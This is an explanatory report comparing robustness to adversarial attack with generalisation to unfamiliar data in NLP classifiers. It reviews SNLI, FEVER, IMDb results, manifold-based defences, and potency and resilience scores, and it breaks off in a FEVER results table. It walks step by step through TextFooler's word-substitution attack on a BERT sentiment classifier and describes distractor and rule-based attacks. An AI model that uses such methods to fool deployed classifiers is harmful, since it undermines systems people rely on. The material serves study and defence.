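# Robustness to attack and generalisation in NLP models, and how cross-testing attacks and models tells them apart

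## Text classifiers, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar test data

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Much of its practical work is sorting texts, such as separating spam from ordinary mail, praise from complaint, or true claims from false ones. A spam filter trained on office email may do badly on text messages because people write those differently. Avoiding this problem requires *generalisation to unseen distributions*, which means accuracy on data that comes from sources unlike the training data and is chosen without regard to the model's errors. The filter may also fail because a spammer keeps rewording a message until a version gets through. Resisting this is called *robustness to attack*, which means keeping correct answers when someone searches for input changes that make the model err.

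The literature often uses "robustness" for both resistance to adversarial attacks and generalisation to unfamiliar test data. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) covered both under that term and remarked that researchers had done little work on how far one carries over to the other.

### Classifiers and their tasks

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. In sentiment classification, the text is usually a review and the labels are "positive" and "negative". For example, "Perfect performance by the actor" should be labelled positive. The correct labels often come from star ratings. In the widely used IMDb collection of film reviews, a score of 4 or less out of 10 counts as negative and 7 or more as positive, and reviews with scores in between are left out, according to *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve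 Robustness* (2022).

Natural language inference is the task of labelling pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if it rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if it does neither. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives this example and introduces SNLI, a corpus of some 570,000 pairs. The team paid about 2,500 online workers to write hypotheses for photo captions. The right label is not always clear. When the team collected five judgments on each of about 57,000 pairs, all five agreed on only 58% of them.

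Fact verification systems must find their own evidence instead of being given a premise. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced 185,445 short claims that a system must check against Wikipedia and mark as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For example, a sentence that places Kauai in Hawaii refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A system can fail by retrieving the wrong sentence or by misjudging the right one. The paper's baseline labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

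### Training, held-out tests and the training distribution

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. BERT-base, one of the language models researchers have attacked most, has 110 million. During training, the network takes a labelled example and scores each possible label. A loss function measures the gap between those scores and the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to narrow the gap. After many thousands of examples, the network usually gives the right label the highest score.

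A trained network usually labels its training examples correctly, but it may have memorised them. One simple classifier that Bowman and colleagues built, based on words and word pairs, reached 99.7% accuracy on its SNLI training pairs and 78.2% on pairs kept out of training. Researchers therefore hold some data back for testing. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs for choosing settings and 10,000 test pairs, and no caption appears in more than one part. Accuracy on unaltered test data like this is called *clean accuracy*.

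A held-out test can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut that also works on the test examples. Such shortcuts are possible because both sets come from the same *training distribution*, the population of texts and labels with its particular topics, lengths, writers and labelling habits. In SNLI, for example, several teams found that a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise, because of how the online workers wrote the hypotheses. A model that relies on these writing habits will do well on SNLI's test pairs, but there is no reason to expect it to do as well on sentences written by other people.

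In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on film reviews from IMDb, where ordinary viewers write at length, and tested them on SST-2, a collection of concise sentences by professional critics. SST-2 serves here as *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, which is test data from a different source than the training data.

| Model trained on IMDb | Accuracy on IMDb (%) | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) |
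|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM (takes words in one by one), word2vec input | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| Convolutional network, word2vec input | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa are Transformer networks that their makers first trained on large amounts of general text and that others then fine-tune, or adjust, to a task. The LSTM scores four points higher than the bag of words on IMDb but almost fifteen points lower on SST-2. Someone who chose between them by held-out IMDb score would therefore have picked the worse model for the critics' sentences in SST-2.

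Testing a model on data from a new source does not always lower its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained BERT-base to judge inferences in telephone transcripts, and it scored 81.4% on transcripts and 82.3% on letters. Moving between reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants also made little difference to most models. One therefore has to measure how far apart two sources are for a given model.

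Natural language inference models can lose much of their accuracy even on test data that looks similar to their training data. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, and all scored between 86% and 90% on SNLI's own test pairs. The models scored between 56% and 76% on MultiNLI, whose writers had nearly the same instructions but worked from premises taken from fiction, government reports and speech. On SICK, a collection built largely by machine, they scored between 53% and 57%. Some of the loss on SICK may come from a difference in labelling, since SICK seems to define contradiction more narrowly and closer to strict logic. A model could therefore apply SNLI's labels correctly and still be marked wrong.

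These models date from 2018 and 2019, and the findings since then are mixed. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites work in which fine-tuning damaged performance on new data, and more recent work in which fine-tuned models generalised well. Large losses still occur. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a detector of machine-written text had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 96.9 on its own benchmark and 67.2 on another. Detectors trained on the second benchmark scored about as well on the first as on the second, possibly because their training texts were more varied.

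The usual remedy is to test on several unfamiliar sources rather than one. BOSS, a 2023 benchmark described in the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs one training source with three unfamiliar ones for each of five tasks. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) similarly uses SST-2 for training and social media posts, product reviews, business reviews and financial news for testing.

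### A word-substitution attack on one short review

An *adversarial attack* is a procedure that searches for a change to an input that makes the model err without changing the correct answer. The changed input is called an *adversarial example*. Changes to an image can be too faint to see, but any change to a text is visible, so attacks on text need a different limit, usually that the meaning stays the same.

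TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is the standard example. It is a *black-box* attack, which needs only the model's predictions and their scores, whereas a *white-box* attack also uses the model's internals. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows its effect on the five-word review above, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT-based classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence. The scores and rejected words in the steps below are made up for illustration, but the first and last texts and their labels are real.

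1. **Rank the words by influence.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the positive score falls. Without "perfect" it drops from 0.99 to 0.55, an influence of 0.44; without "performance" it drops by 0.04, and without "actor" by 0.02. (If a deletion flips the label by itself, the rise in the other label's score counts too.) The program then discards function words such as "by" and "the", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
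2. **Propose replacements.** For "perfect", the top word, it looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a table of word vectors designed to bring synonyms together. Say these include "flawless", "spotless", "complete" and "perfectly".
3. **Filter them.** "Perfectly" goes, since it is an adverb and the original is an adjective. A separate program then compares each new sentence as a whole with the old one and rejects those below a set similarity, which removes "complete". Such filters let some bad substitutions through, so the validity of the results needs a check of its own.
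4. **Query the model.** "Flawless performance by the actor" is still positive, at 0.90. "Spotless performance by the actor" comes back negative, with 100% confidence.
5. **Stop when the label flips.** If several candidates had flipped it, the program would have kept the one closest in meaning. If none had, it would have kept the word that lowered the positive score most and gone on to "performance". When the words run out with the label unchanged, the attack has failed.

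On full-length IMDb reviews, this procedure cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words on average and sent the model 1,134 queries per review. Most of the drop in accuracy depends on the first step, which ranks the words. Jin and colleagues repeated the attack on short film reviews without that step, replacing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the unaltered reviews to 68.3% with random choice and 11.5% with ranking.

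Character attacks insert, delete, swap or replace letters to imitate typing errors. Word-substitution attacks, such as TextFooler, replace words with near-synonyms. Paraphrase attacks reword the whole sentence. Distractor attacks keep the original wording and add text that doesn't affect the right answer. These types of attack call for different defences. An ordinary spellchecker may undo many character changes, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out, but it won't flag a substituted word like "spotless", which is spelled correctly.

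### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Suppose a classifier answers 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack flips 45 of those 90. Its clean accuracy is 90%. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of all test examples still correct afterwards: 45 of 100, or 45%. *Attack success rate* is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong: 45 of 90, or 50%. The ten reviews that the model got wrong from the start count against its accuracy but not in the attack's favour. The three figures fit together:

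accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A classifier with a clean accuracy of 90% falls to 45% if an attack flips half of its correct answers. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% also ends at 45% if the attack flips only a quarter of its correct answers. The second classifier resists the attack better but is no more accurate under it, so either the attack's success rate or the accuracy under attack can mislead when reported alone. In a real run from TextAttack's documentation, an LSTM classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. The character attack DeepWordBug flipped 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%, which left 29 of the 200 correct, or 14.5%.

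Published success rates use different denominators. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, which would make the rate in the first example 45% instead of 50%. Jin and colleagues divide wrong predictions by "the total number of adversarial examples", which could mean the whole test set or only the examples the model classified correctly before the attack. Their figures match the second reading. TextFooler reduced one inference model's accuracy on SNLI from 84.3% to 3.5%, and they report a success rate of 95.8%, which is 80.8 divided by 84.3. For language models trained to refuse harmful requests, "success rate" means the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output.

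### From reading comprehension to models that follow instructions

Adversarial examples began with images in 2013. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits the first attack on neural networks for text to Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They tested systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by adding a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph named John Elway, and a leading system answered correctly. After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

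Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score (here the overlap between the given answer and the true one) fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For that attack, Jia and Liang tried up to five distractors per question and kept the most damaging one. Even a single distractor picked at random, without querying the model, lowered the score of the system in the Super Bowl example from 80.0 to 46.9, while people's scores on the same random distractors fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" misses a difference that matters a great deal. This is nearly the reverse of the weakness TextFooler exploits, where a model changes its label for "spotless" even though the difference hardly matters.

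More attacks followed, each with its own code, test sample and target models, which made their results hard to compare. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack to fix this. It breaks any attack into four parts: a goal (flip the label), a set of constraints (keep the meaning), a transformation (swap in a synonym) and a search method (start with the most influential word). By 2020 the toolkit included 16 published attacks and 82 trained models to test them on.

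Attacks were first studied on classifiers, but there are now counterparts for search rankers and for the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). Classification often no longer needs a dedicated classifier. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a general language model does natural language inference from a written instruction that defines each label in a line. It made no substantial difference whether the test pairs came from the same genre as the examples. Such models are still open to attack. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports adversarial texts that caused GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both models from 2024, to misclassify inputs on four classification tasks.

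Large language models are harder to test on unfamiliar data, because their training text covers so much that one can seldom be sure a given source is new to them. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested such models for both kinds of robustness, and listed among its assumptions that its out-of-distribution datasets were in fact out of distribution. Tests of an LSTM trained only on IMDb reviews don't need that assumption, because all of its training data is known.

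## How resisting an attack differs from generalising

Robustness to attack and generalisation to unseen distributions are both accuracies, but on inputs chosen in different ways. Let f be a classifier, x a text and y its correct label. Let c(x, y) equal 1 if f gives x the label y, and 0 otherwise.

### Averages and worst cases

Generalisation to an unseen distribution is a plain average:

OOD accuracy = E_Q [ c(x, y) ]

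Q is the new distribution, such as critics' sentences for a classifier trained on viewers' reviews. E_Q is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from Q. The tester chooses Q before scoring anything and uses the same Q for every model. In practice, the tester estimates the average from a sample of labelled texts.

Robustness to attack has a minimum inside the average:

robust accuracy = E_P [ min over x′ in S(x) of c(x′, y) ]

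P is the distribution of the original test texts, usually the training distribution. S(x) is the set of texts the rules let an attacker turn x into, including x itself, and x′ is any member of that set. The label stays y because the rules should preserve the meaning. Since c is either 0 or 1, the minimum is 1 only if f labels every text in S(x) correctly.

An attack can rarely check all of S(x), so accuracy under attack is only an estimate of robust accuracy. The estimate is usually too high, because any error the search misses counts as a correct answer. Invalid adversarial examples, whose true label has changed, lower the estimate.

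A third quantity has its minimum outside the average. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the word *environment* for a data source with its own vocabulary, style and biases, such as formal book reviews or informal tweets. Each environment e has its own distribution P^e of texts and labels. Their aim is a classifier whose average loss is as low as possible in whichever environment suits it least. In terms of accuracy, the quantity to raise is

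worst-environment accuracy = min over e in W of E_e [ c(x, y) ]

where W is the collection of environments and E_e is the average over P^e. The worst case here is one environment for all the texts, whereas an attacker can choose a different change for each text.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews correctly. A tester then rewrites each review three times, using a different fixed rule each time. The classifier mislabels 5 rewrites under the first rule, 8 under the second and 10 under the third, and no review fails under more than one rule.

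| Version of the 100 reviews | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100 |
| British spelling throughout | 95 |
| Lower case throughout | 92 |
| Contractions written out | 90 |
| Whichever of these versions is worst for each review | 77 |

If Q is the British-spelling version, OOD accuracy is 95%, worst-environment accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is 77%. This order holds whenever the environments are rewritings that S(x) allows. Each rewritten review is in S(x), so the model's score on it can't be lower than the minimum over S(x), and averaging over the reviews preserves the inequality. Worst-environment accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy on any environment in W.

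The lower half of that ordering need not hold for environments that weren't made by rewriting the same texts. For example, tweets are not rewritten film reviews, so a model's accuracy on tweets may be higher or lower than its robust accuracy on reviews.

### Sixty million versions of one sentence

A sentence with ten replaceable words and five acceptable substitutes for each has 6^10 = 60,466,176 versions, since each position has six options, counting the original word. If a classifier misclassifies one version in a million, it fails on about 60 of them.

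Random testing would almost never find the versions that the classifier misreads. A tester who tried one random version of each of 10,000 such sentences would have a 99% chance of seeing no errors. The classifier's accuracy on random versions is 99.9999%, but its robust accuracy on the same sentences is zero because it misreads at least one version of each.

The set of versions grows quickly as the rules loosen. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that if any word in the vocabulary may replace any other, a text of T words has K^T versions, where K is the vocabulary size. For ten words and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is about 6 × 10^44. Even the 60 million versions would take almost 17 hours to check at a thousand queries a second, so real attacks use shortcuts instead of checking every version.

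A search in the style of TextFooler would test ten deletions and then at most fifty substitutions, keeping whichever swap lowers the model's confidence most. This works if confidence falls step by step on the way to an error. If the 60 failures were scattered at random and unrelated to the confidence scores, a search of fifty substitutions would find one about once in 20,000 runs. The model would then score almost perfectly against this attack even though its robust accuracy was zero.

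Whether failures exist is thus a separate question from whether an attack can reach them. This distinction is central to *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026). The paper defines an *escape set* as the data points from which an allowed change of at most a given size reaches the model's decision boundary. How much of the data lies in that set depends on the model, the data and the allowed changes. Whether an attack reaches the boundary also depends on what the attacker can observe during the attack. Huang compares this to the difference in computer science between a problem having solutions and a procedure being able to find one. The work is purely theoretical and treats inputs as points in continuous space, so it doesn't apply directly to word swaps, but the distinction carries over.

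The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and real classifiers may misread a much larger share of versions. But Jin and colleagues did find a gap between guided and unguided changes. TextFooler did far less damage to BERT when it chose words at random.

### Resistant classifiers that generalise badly

A classifier that labels every text "positive" has an attack success rate of zero, since no rewording can change its output. If half the reviews in a test are positive, its accuracy is 50% both before and after the attack. That is well above BERT's accuracy on IMDb under TextFooler, although only BERT is useful. The classifier's accuracy won't drop on a new source either, provided half of the new texts are positive too. A small drop from familiar to unfamiliar data therefore doesn't prove that a model generalises, and one has to look at the accuracy itself.

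A more realistic case is a sentiment classifier trained on a site where most reviewers end with a mark such as "8/10". Suppose it corrects the spelling of each review and then bases its answer on the mark. It might score 95% on reviews from the site and still 95% after a character attack on the words, since the spelling correction undoes the changes and the classifier relies on the mark anyway. But it can only guess on critics' sentences without marks. It is robust to one attack but generalises badly, since it fails on the new source even though nobody searched for its errors there.

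Grunenwald and colleagues built cues of this kind into real texts. In one design, they inserted tokens that matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in another and none in the test environment. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model for relying on cues whose link to the label varies between environments. Across three text datasets and three ways of creating the cue, the penalised classifiers scored 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points higher than the ordinary ones when the cue was reversed, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on familiar data, where the cue still helped.

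The ordinary classifiers had evidently relied on the cue. The researchers chose a complete reversal, which is harsher than most real changes of source, because it lowers the accuracy of models that rely on the cue. But they made this choice once for all models and did not use any model's answers to select the texts, so by the definitions above it is a test of generalisation.

### Whether robustness is a kind of generalisation

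Li and colleagues group the two properties together, treating adversarial robustness, generalisation across domains and resistance to dataset biases as three cases of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. On this view, the texts in an attack come from a new distribution close to the original one.

This view is attractive because it offers one explanation for failures to generalise and failures under attack. A model may learn to associate a word with a label when the association holds only in its training data. It will then fail on a source where the word is absent or means something else, and an attacker who finds the word can exploit it too. *Robustness in Large Language Models* makes the same connection, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining on general text helps with both problems. If both failures often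 have the same cause, it is reasonable to study them together.

Surveys differ in how far they unify the two. *Robustness in Large Language Models* gives one definition that covers attacks, shifts in data and much else, but then lists seven separate dimensions and warns that improving one might harm another. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, go further and write a single formula for the model parameters that minimise the loss under the largest perturbation, which may be either the most noise that a prompt can carry or the greatest distance between two data distributions. But noise applies to one prompt at a time and distance to a whole population of texts, so in the notation above, the maximum over noise belongs inside the average and the maximum over distributions belongs outside it. The formula doesn't specify where the maximum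 goes, and the survey then discusses adversarial and OOD robustness separately.

Some benchmarks are built on the assumption that robustness is a form of generalisation. In *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) count it as one of three types, alongside coping with new domains and combining familiar parts in new ways. They ranked 72 trained model instances on each test file. One robustness file contained SNLI pairs machine-translated into Portuguese and back, and another contained Jia and Liang's reading-comprehension paragraphs with distracting sentences.

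The rankings agreed well, with rank correlations of at least 0.67 (1 would mean identical order) for every pair of files within a task. Models that did well on one type of test tended to do well on the others. But Dutt and colleagues gave every model the same files and didn't run an attack against any of the 72 models, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would rank under attack.

The obvious objection to the unified view is that an attack produces different texts for different models. If Q_f is the distribution of texts that an attack produces against model f, and Q_g is the distribution it produces against model g, then scoring both models under direct attack compares f on Q_f with g on Q_g. An OOD test instead evaluates both models on the same distribution Q.

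When they discuss scoring, Li and colleagues largely concede that resisting an attack differs from generalising. They call tests on new domains "data-based" because these use the same metrics as ordinary tests, and tests of adversarial robustness "method-based" because the score reflects how well the attack method worked. They consider it "meaningless" to report ordinary accuracy on adversarial examples made against the model being tested.

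Suppose an attack succeeds against model A on 3 of 100 reviews and against model B on 80, and only the successful attacks are saved. Each model then scores 0% on its own saved reviews, because they are exactly the ones it got wrong. Only the attack success rate shows the difference between the models.

The reply has two weak points. The first is that a model-dependent test can still be a fair comparison. An oral examiner who follows up on each candidate's mistakes asks everyone different questions, but can give everyone the same time and apply the same standard. Likewise, an attack can use the same rules and query limit against every model, even though the models are tested on different texts.

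The other weakness is more serious, because many "adversarial" tests aren't attacks on the model being scored. If someone tests RoBERTa on a saved file of the examples that TextFooler made against BERT, the file is fixed and was made without using RoBERTa's errors. The examples are a direct attack on BERT, but for RoBERTa they are an ordinary OOD test set, even if an unusually hard one. Researchers call this a transferred attack, and Li and colleagues class it as data-based for the same reason. The reply therefore fails for any fixed file of adversarial examples, including the ones that Dutt and colleagues used.

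The dispute is partly about what the word "environment" means. Suppose the example of the 100 reviews had a fourth rewriting rule, "give each review whichever version f misclassifies". Worst-environment accuracy would then fall to 77%, the same as the robust accuracy. If this rule counts as an environment, robustness is mathematically equivalent to generalisation to the worst environment.

But the new rule refers to f, so it has to change whenever the model changes. A second model's score on texts generated by attacking the first would not measure how well the second holds up when the attack targets it. Using separate names for the two properties makes this difference clear. Experiments are needed to find out whether models that have one property tend to have the other.

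### Adversarial images on and off the data manifold

A study of images suggests that where an attack is allowed to search also matters. A 28-by-28-pixel image consists of 784 numbers, but most combinations of 784 numbers look like static. Images of handwritten letters vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness, size and position. If each possible image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, the plausible letters lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, which researchers call the *data manifold*.

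Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared attacks that could leave this surface with attacks that had to stay on it. Their regular attack looks for

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where x is the image, δ is the change to its pixels, L is the loss, and ε is the limit on the change, here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack first converts the image into a short code z that describes its features. It then changes the code by a small amount ζ and converts the result back into an image:

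max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of z changed by more than η

Here dec is the decoder that turns codes into images, and η, also 0.3, limits how much the code can change. A valid on-manifold example must fool the classifier while y remains the most probable label under the true data distribution. This rules out turning a 5 into an image that is more likely a 6.

The team first tested this on letters from 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, tilted, scaled and rotated themselves, so they knew the manifold exactly. Regular adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and the nearest point on it was nearly always the original image. On-manifold examples changed the image in recognisable ways. In a set of clothing pictures, for instance, the attack removed the collar from a pullover.

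The researchers then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one. With more training data, both the error on held-out images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The success rate of regular attacks barely changed, except for classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, and that regular robustness is mostly independent of it when only the amount of training data varies.

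A search confined to the manifold of plausible images finds the sort of mistake that also turns up in an ordinary test, while a search that may leave the manifold finds errors that ordinary test images hardly ever reveal. Both kinds of example come from searching for the model's errors, so the search alone can't account for the difference between robustness and generalisation in these experiments.

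Stutz and colleagues also dispute two arguments that accurate models can't be robust. They object that one theoretical argument lets the attacker change the true label, and that one experimental argument compares different architectures. They found that, within one architecture, better generalisation did not make a model less robust. They accept that different architectures and training methods may balance accuracy and robustness differently.

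"Generalisation" in this study means accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution, which this report calls clean accuracy. The experiments don't measure accuracy on a new source. Texts or images from a new source may lie off the old manifold, so one can't equate "off-manifold" with "adversarial" and "on-manifold" with "unfamiliar". Where the team had to approximate the manifold with a trained model, the on-manifold result was weaker for clothing, and most of the on-manifold examples for photographs of faces looked unrealistic.

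### The manifold idea in text

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so it isn't obvious what a manifold of texts would be. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, looked for one in the model's representation of texts. A network such as BERT turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a final layer picks the label. Nguyen and Luu trained a second network to generate embeddings like those of natural texts. They then sampled embeddings from this network and used the distance from a new text's embedding to the closest sample as the text's distance from the manifold.

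They compared three versions of the IMDb test reviews: the originals, adversarial versions from BERT-Attack (a word-substitution attack in which BERT proposes the replacements), and versions in which random synonyms replaced the same share of words. The adversarial versions lay clearly further from the manifold than the originals, while the random versions lay about as close as the originals. The attack's choice of substitutions therefore moves a review off the manifold, rather than substitution itself. The sixty-million example showed the same contrast between random and searched-for changes, and here it appears inside the model.

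However, some contrast is to be expected, because the final layer receives only the embedding. An attack that flips the label must therefore move the embedding, while a random change that leaves the label alone need not move it much. But the attacks mostly didn't move the embedding to a natural position for reviews of the opposite label, although they could have.

Nguyen and Luu used the finding to build a defence that replaces each embedding, before it reaches the final layer, with the nearest one that the second network generates. They measured clean accuracy on all IMDb test reviews and accuracy under attack on samples of 1,000.

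| Classifier on IMDb | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.15 | 2.3 |
| BERT with the defence | 92.17 | 44.2 |
| RoBERTa | 93.24 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa with the defence | 93.26 | 66.8 |
| XLNet (another pretrained Transformer) | 93.59 | 2.3 |
| XLNet with the defence | 93.62 | 37.9 |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.03 points, while accuracy under attack rose by 36 to 66 points. An ordinary held-out test could not have distinguished the defended models from the undefended ones. This agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found for regular attacks on images. Both results concern clean accuracy, and Nguyen and Luu did not test the defended models on reviews from another source.

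They did not test the other half of the image result, that on-manifold robustness tracks generalisation, on text. To do so, they would have had to build attacks that stay on the text manifold and compare the success rate with test error. There is evidence that successful attacks on text tend to leave the manifold, but not that the attacks which stay on it behave like ordinary test errors.

Language models' representations may not even form a manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject the hypothesis for a number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) in several language models, including Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llemma 7B. Those tests concern single tokens, whereas Nguyen and Luu worked with embeddings of whole texts and assumed that these lie on several disconnected surfaces instead of one. The results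 don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that the geometry used for images applies unchanged to text.

Researchers still use the idea as a working assumption. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses it to build a detector, on the premise that a model trained to fill in missing words has learned what normal text looks like and should react differently to adversarial text. Such a detector can be useful even if normal texts don't form a manifold in the strict sense, as long as adversarial texts look unusual to the model.

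## Scoring several attacks against several models

Accuracy under attack depends on both the attack and the model. If a classifier gets only 32% of its test examples right under an attack, we can't tell from that score alone whether the attack is strong, the classifier is weak in general, or the classifier has trouble with this particular kind of change. Testing a second model on the same attack shows whether the attack also works well on other models, and testing the same model on a second attack shows whether it also does badly under other attacks.

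### Building an attack-by-model table

An *attack-by-model table* has a score for every combination of attack and model. The procedure is simple, and each step rules out a different mistake.

1. Fix the task, the labels and the original test items. If one attack starts from film reviews and another from news stories, the difference between them may come from the texts.
2. Run every attack on those items, and have people check a sample of the results for nonsense and wrong labels.
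3. Give every model the output of every attack, and the unaltered items as well. (A direct attack produces different texts for each model, so its rules and query limit have to stay the same instead.)
4. Score every pair with the same measure.
5. Average along a model's row to see how well it holds up in general, and down an attack's column to see how much damage the attack does in general.

A single row is enough to rank the attacks, but the ranking may hold only for that model. Likewise, if the models are ranked from a single column, a different attack might reverse the order.

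### Potency and resilience

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed a summary figure for each column and each row, using the FEVER fact-checking task. The task's main measure, the *FEVER score*, is the share of claims for which a system gives the right label and, if the label is "supported" or "refuted", also returns a complete set of evidence sentences. The answer "not enough info" needs no evidence, so a system that gives it for every claim scores 33.33% when the three labels are equally common (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*).

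Let f(s, a) be the score of system s on the claims from attack a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let c_a be the attack's *correctness rate*, the share of its claims that are grammatical, rightly labelled and within the task's rules. Then

potency(a) = c_a × average over all systems s of [ 1 − f(s, a) ]

resilience(s) = sum over a of [ c_a × f(s, a) ] / sum over a of c_a

Potency is the average error rate of systems on an attack's claims, multiplied by c_a, the share of those claims that are valid. Without c_a, it is called *raw potency*. Resilience is a system's average score across attacks, with more weight given to attacks that have more valid claims. Both measures use only scores under attack, not the scores before it, so an unaltered set of claims also has a potency above zero, because systems make mistakes on it too.

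The plan for a second FEVER competition, FEVER 2.0, used simpler versions of potency and resilience. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) first remove the invalid claims. "Potency" is then the average error rate on the valid claims, and "adjusted potency" is potency times the share of claims that were valid. A system's resilience is its FEVER score on all the valid claims pooled together.

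If every attack supplies the same number of claims, pooling gives each attack the same weight as the formula with c_a. The two versions then differ only in whether invalid claims affect f. If the numbers are unequal, the weights can differ a lot. In the eventual FEVER 2.0 test set, one team supplied 79 claims and another 501. The smaller set, 85% of which was valid, would carry 27% of the weight under the formula with c_a and 7% under pooling.

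### Six fact-checking systems and five sets of claims

The 2019 study tested six systems. Four had come top in the first FEVER competition: NSMN (team name UNC), HexaF (UCL), Enhanced ESIM (Athene) and one built on a pretrained Transformer (Papelo). FEVER papers also refer to these systems by their team names. The other two were baselines that find evidence by TF-IDF, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight. One judges the evidence with an inference network named ESIM and the other with Decomposable Attention (DA).

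The researchers used three kinds of attack. For the first, they looked for common sentence patterns in FEVER's training claims and wrote 61 rules to rewrite the claims. Nineteen rules keep the meaning, 19 negate the claim simply, and 23 negate it in a more complex way. For example, the FEVER claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is false because D'Antoni produced it. One rule turns this into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", which is still false, and another inserts "not", which makes it true.

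The second kind, SEARs (semantically equivalent adversarial rules), looks for replacements such as "film" for "movie" that should keep the meaning but change a model's answer. Thorne and colleagues made three sets of claims this way. They derived the rules for the first set from NSMN's answers to 9,999 claims, which took over two months, and those for the second from its answers to 1,000 claims, which took about a day. The rules for the third came from an earlier attack on a sentiment classifier. The first two sets therefore targeted NSMN, while all three tested the other five systems on claims made against another model.

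The third kind paraphrases a claim by swapping nouns and adjectives for synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, then translating the sentence into another language and back.

The attacks generated between 3,668 and 21,348 new claims per set from 9,999 test claims. The team drew 1,000 claims from each set, with the three labels in equal numbers. They estimated the correctness rate by checking about 100 claims per set without knowing the systems' answers. The table gives the FEVER scores in per cent, with the averages added.

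| System | Rules | SEARs (9,999 claims) | SEARs (1,000 claims) | SEARs (sentiment) | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.36 | 58.26 | 62.66 | 68.67 | 44.24 | 58.04 |
| NSMN | 48.85 | 47.85 | 53.35 | 64.56 | 39.44 | 50.81 |
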